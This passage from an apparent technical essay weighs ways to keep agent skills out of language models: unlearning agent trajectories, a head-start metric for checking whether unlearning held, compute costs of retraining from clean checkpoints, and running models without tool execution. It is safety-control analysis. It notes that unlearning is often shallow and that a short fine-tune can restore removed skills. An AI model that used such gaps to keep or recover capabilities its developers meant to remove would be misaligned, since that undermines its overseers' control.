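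Leaving out agent training may still be worthwhile for Bengio and others who worry about inherited goals, because whoever later makes the model an agent at least chooses which examples it learns from.

### Removing the skill afterwards

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen some of its data. A basic version trains on two sets of text at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

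The first term keeps the loss low on text the model should still handle well. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on text the model should forget, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. To remove agent skill, a developer would put agent trajectories in the forget set and ordinary documents in the retain set.

The two sets would have a lot in common. Carrying the name of a town from a tool's output into the next call is much the same task as carrying a party's name from the first page of a contract into a summary. Raising the loss on trajectories could make the model worse at both. If the developer protects the summaries well enough, the model may keep the general ability and lose only the tool-call format, which a few examples could restore.

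*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) applies unlearning to agents, but it aims to preserve tool use, despite the phrase "Agentic Tool Unlearning" in its subtitle. It addresses the problem that an agent can look up knowledge it was made to forget. For instance, if a developer makes a model forget someone's home address, the model may search for it.

The method first removes the forbidden information from the weights. It then trains the agent on whole trajectories, penalising it for using tools to find that information or including it in an answer, and rewarding it for correct tool use on other questions. The paper therefore provides no evidence that a developer can remove tool use as a general skill. The second stage is itself agent training, so a company that used the method could no longer claim even that its own training included no agent training.

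A developer who tried to remove the whole skill would have to check that it was really gone. Unlearning in other areas has often proved shallow, with a short fine-tune restoring much of what the model seemed to have forgotten. A test on a few agent benchmarks wouldn't reveal this. A better test is to compare how fast the treated checkpoint and a plain one learn. Let $n(s)$ be the number of agent trajectories a checkpoint needs to reach a score $s$. The head start is

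$$H = \frac{n_{\text{plain}}(s)}{n_{\text{treated}}(s)}$$

In the Kimi-Dev experiments, the plain base needed 5,016 trajectories to reach a score that the mid-trained model reached with about 200, so $H$ was about 25 before any attempt at removal. If unlearning reduced $H$ to 1, the model would have no head start over the plain base. If the model scored zero straight after unlearning but needed only 300 trajectories to catch up, $H$ would still be about 17, so most of the head start would remain.

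This test needs a checkpoint from before the agent data, which most open-weight developers don't release. A downstream developer who has one could avoid the problem by building on it instead. Unlearning is therefore most tempting for models released without such a checkpoint, like GLM-5 and Kimi K3, but nobody outside the companies that made them can properly check whether it worked.

### What the options cost

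Ai2's training speeds give a rough price for repeating a stage. Its 7-billion-parameter model processed 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, so 100 billion tokens of mid-training would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is around $11,000. The 32-billion-parameter model ran at 1,960 tokens per second, so the same training would take about 14,200 GPU-hours, or $43,000. These figures leave out failed runs, staff time and any extension to longer documents.

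Training from scratch takes far more compute at the same model size. Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would take about 214,000 GPU-hours at that speed, nearly 60 times as many as its mid-training. Pre-training a small model is feasible, though. Ai2 reports that pre-training the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on eight newer GPUs, and the largest about a week on 128.

| Option | Main cost | Claim it could support |
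|---|---|---|
| Use a fully open base | Weaker mathematics and code than the best open-weight models, plus a search of the data | Lineage claim, if the search finds no agent data |
| Use a checkpoint from before mid-training | Much weaker mathematics and a short context | Lineage claim, if the pre-training data is also clean |
| Add clean mid-training to that checkpoint | About 3,600 GPU-hours at 7B or 14,200 at 32B | Lineage claim, if both sets of data are clean |
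| Train from scratch on filtered text | About 190 GPU-hours for the smallest Olmicro or 21,500 for the largest, in pre-training alone | Lineage claim, with the fewest gaps in the evidence |
| Unlearn the skill | Possible damage to other skills, plus extensive testing | Capability claim, if the skill stays gone in tests |

A company that only wants to stop its own product from acting can take the easier step of running the model on its own servers without tools. The contract summariser could still write a tool call, but nothing would carry it out. This protects customers however the base model was trained, as long as the company keeps the weights private and never connects the output to anything that executes it.
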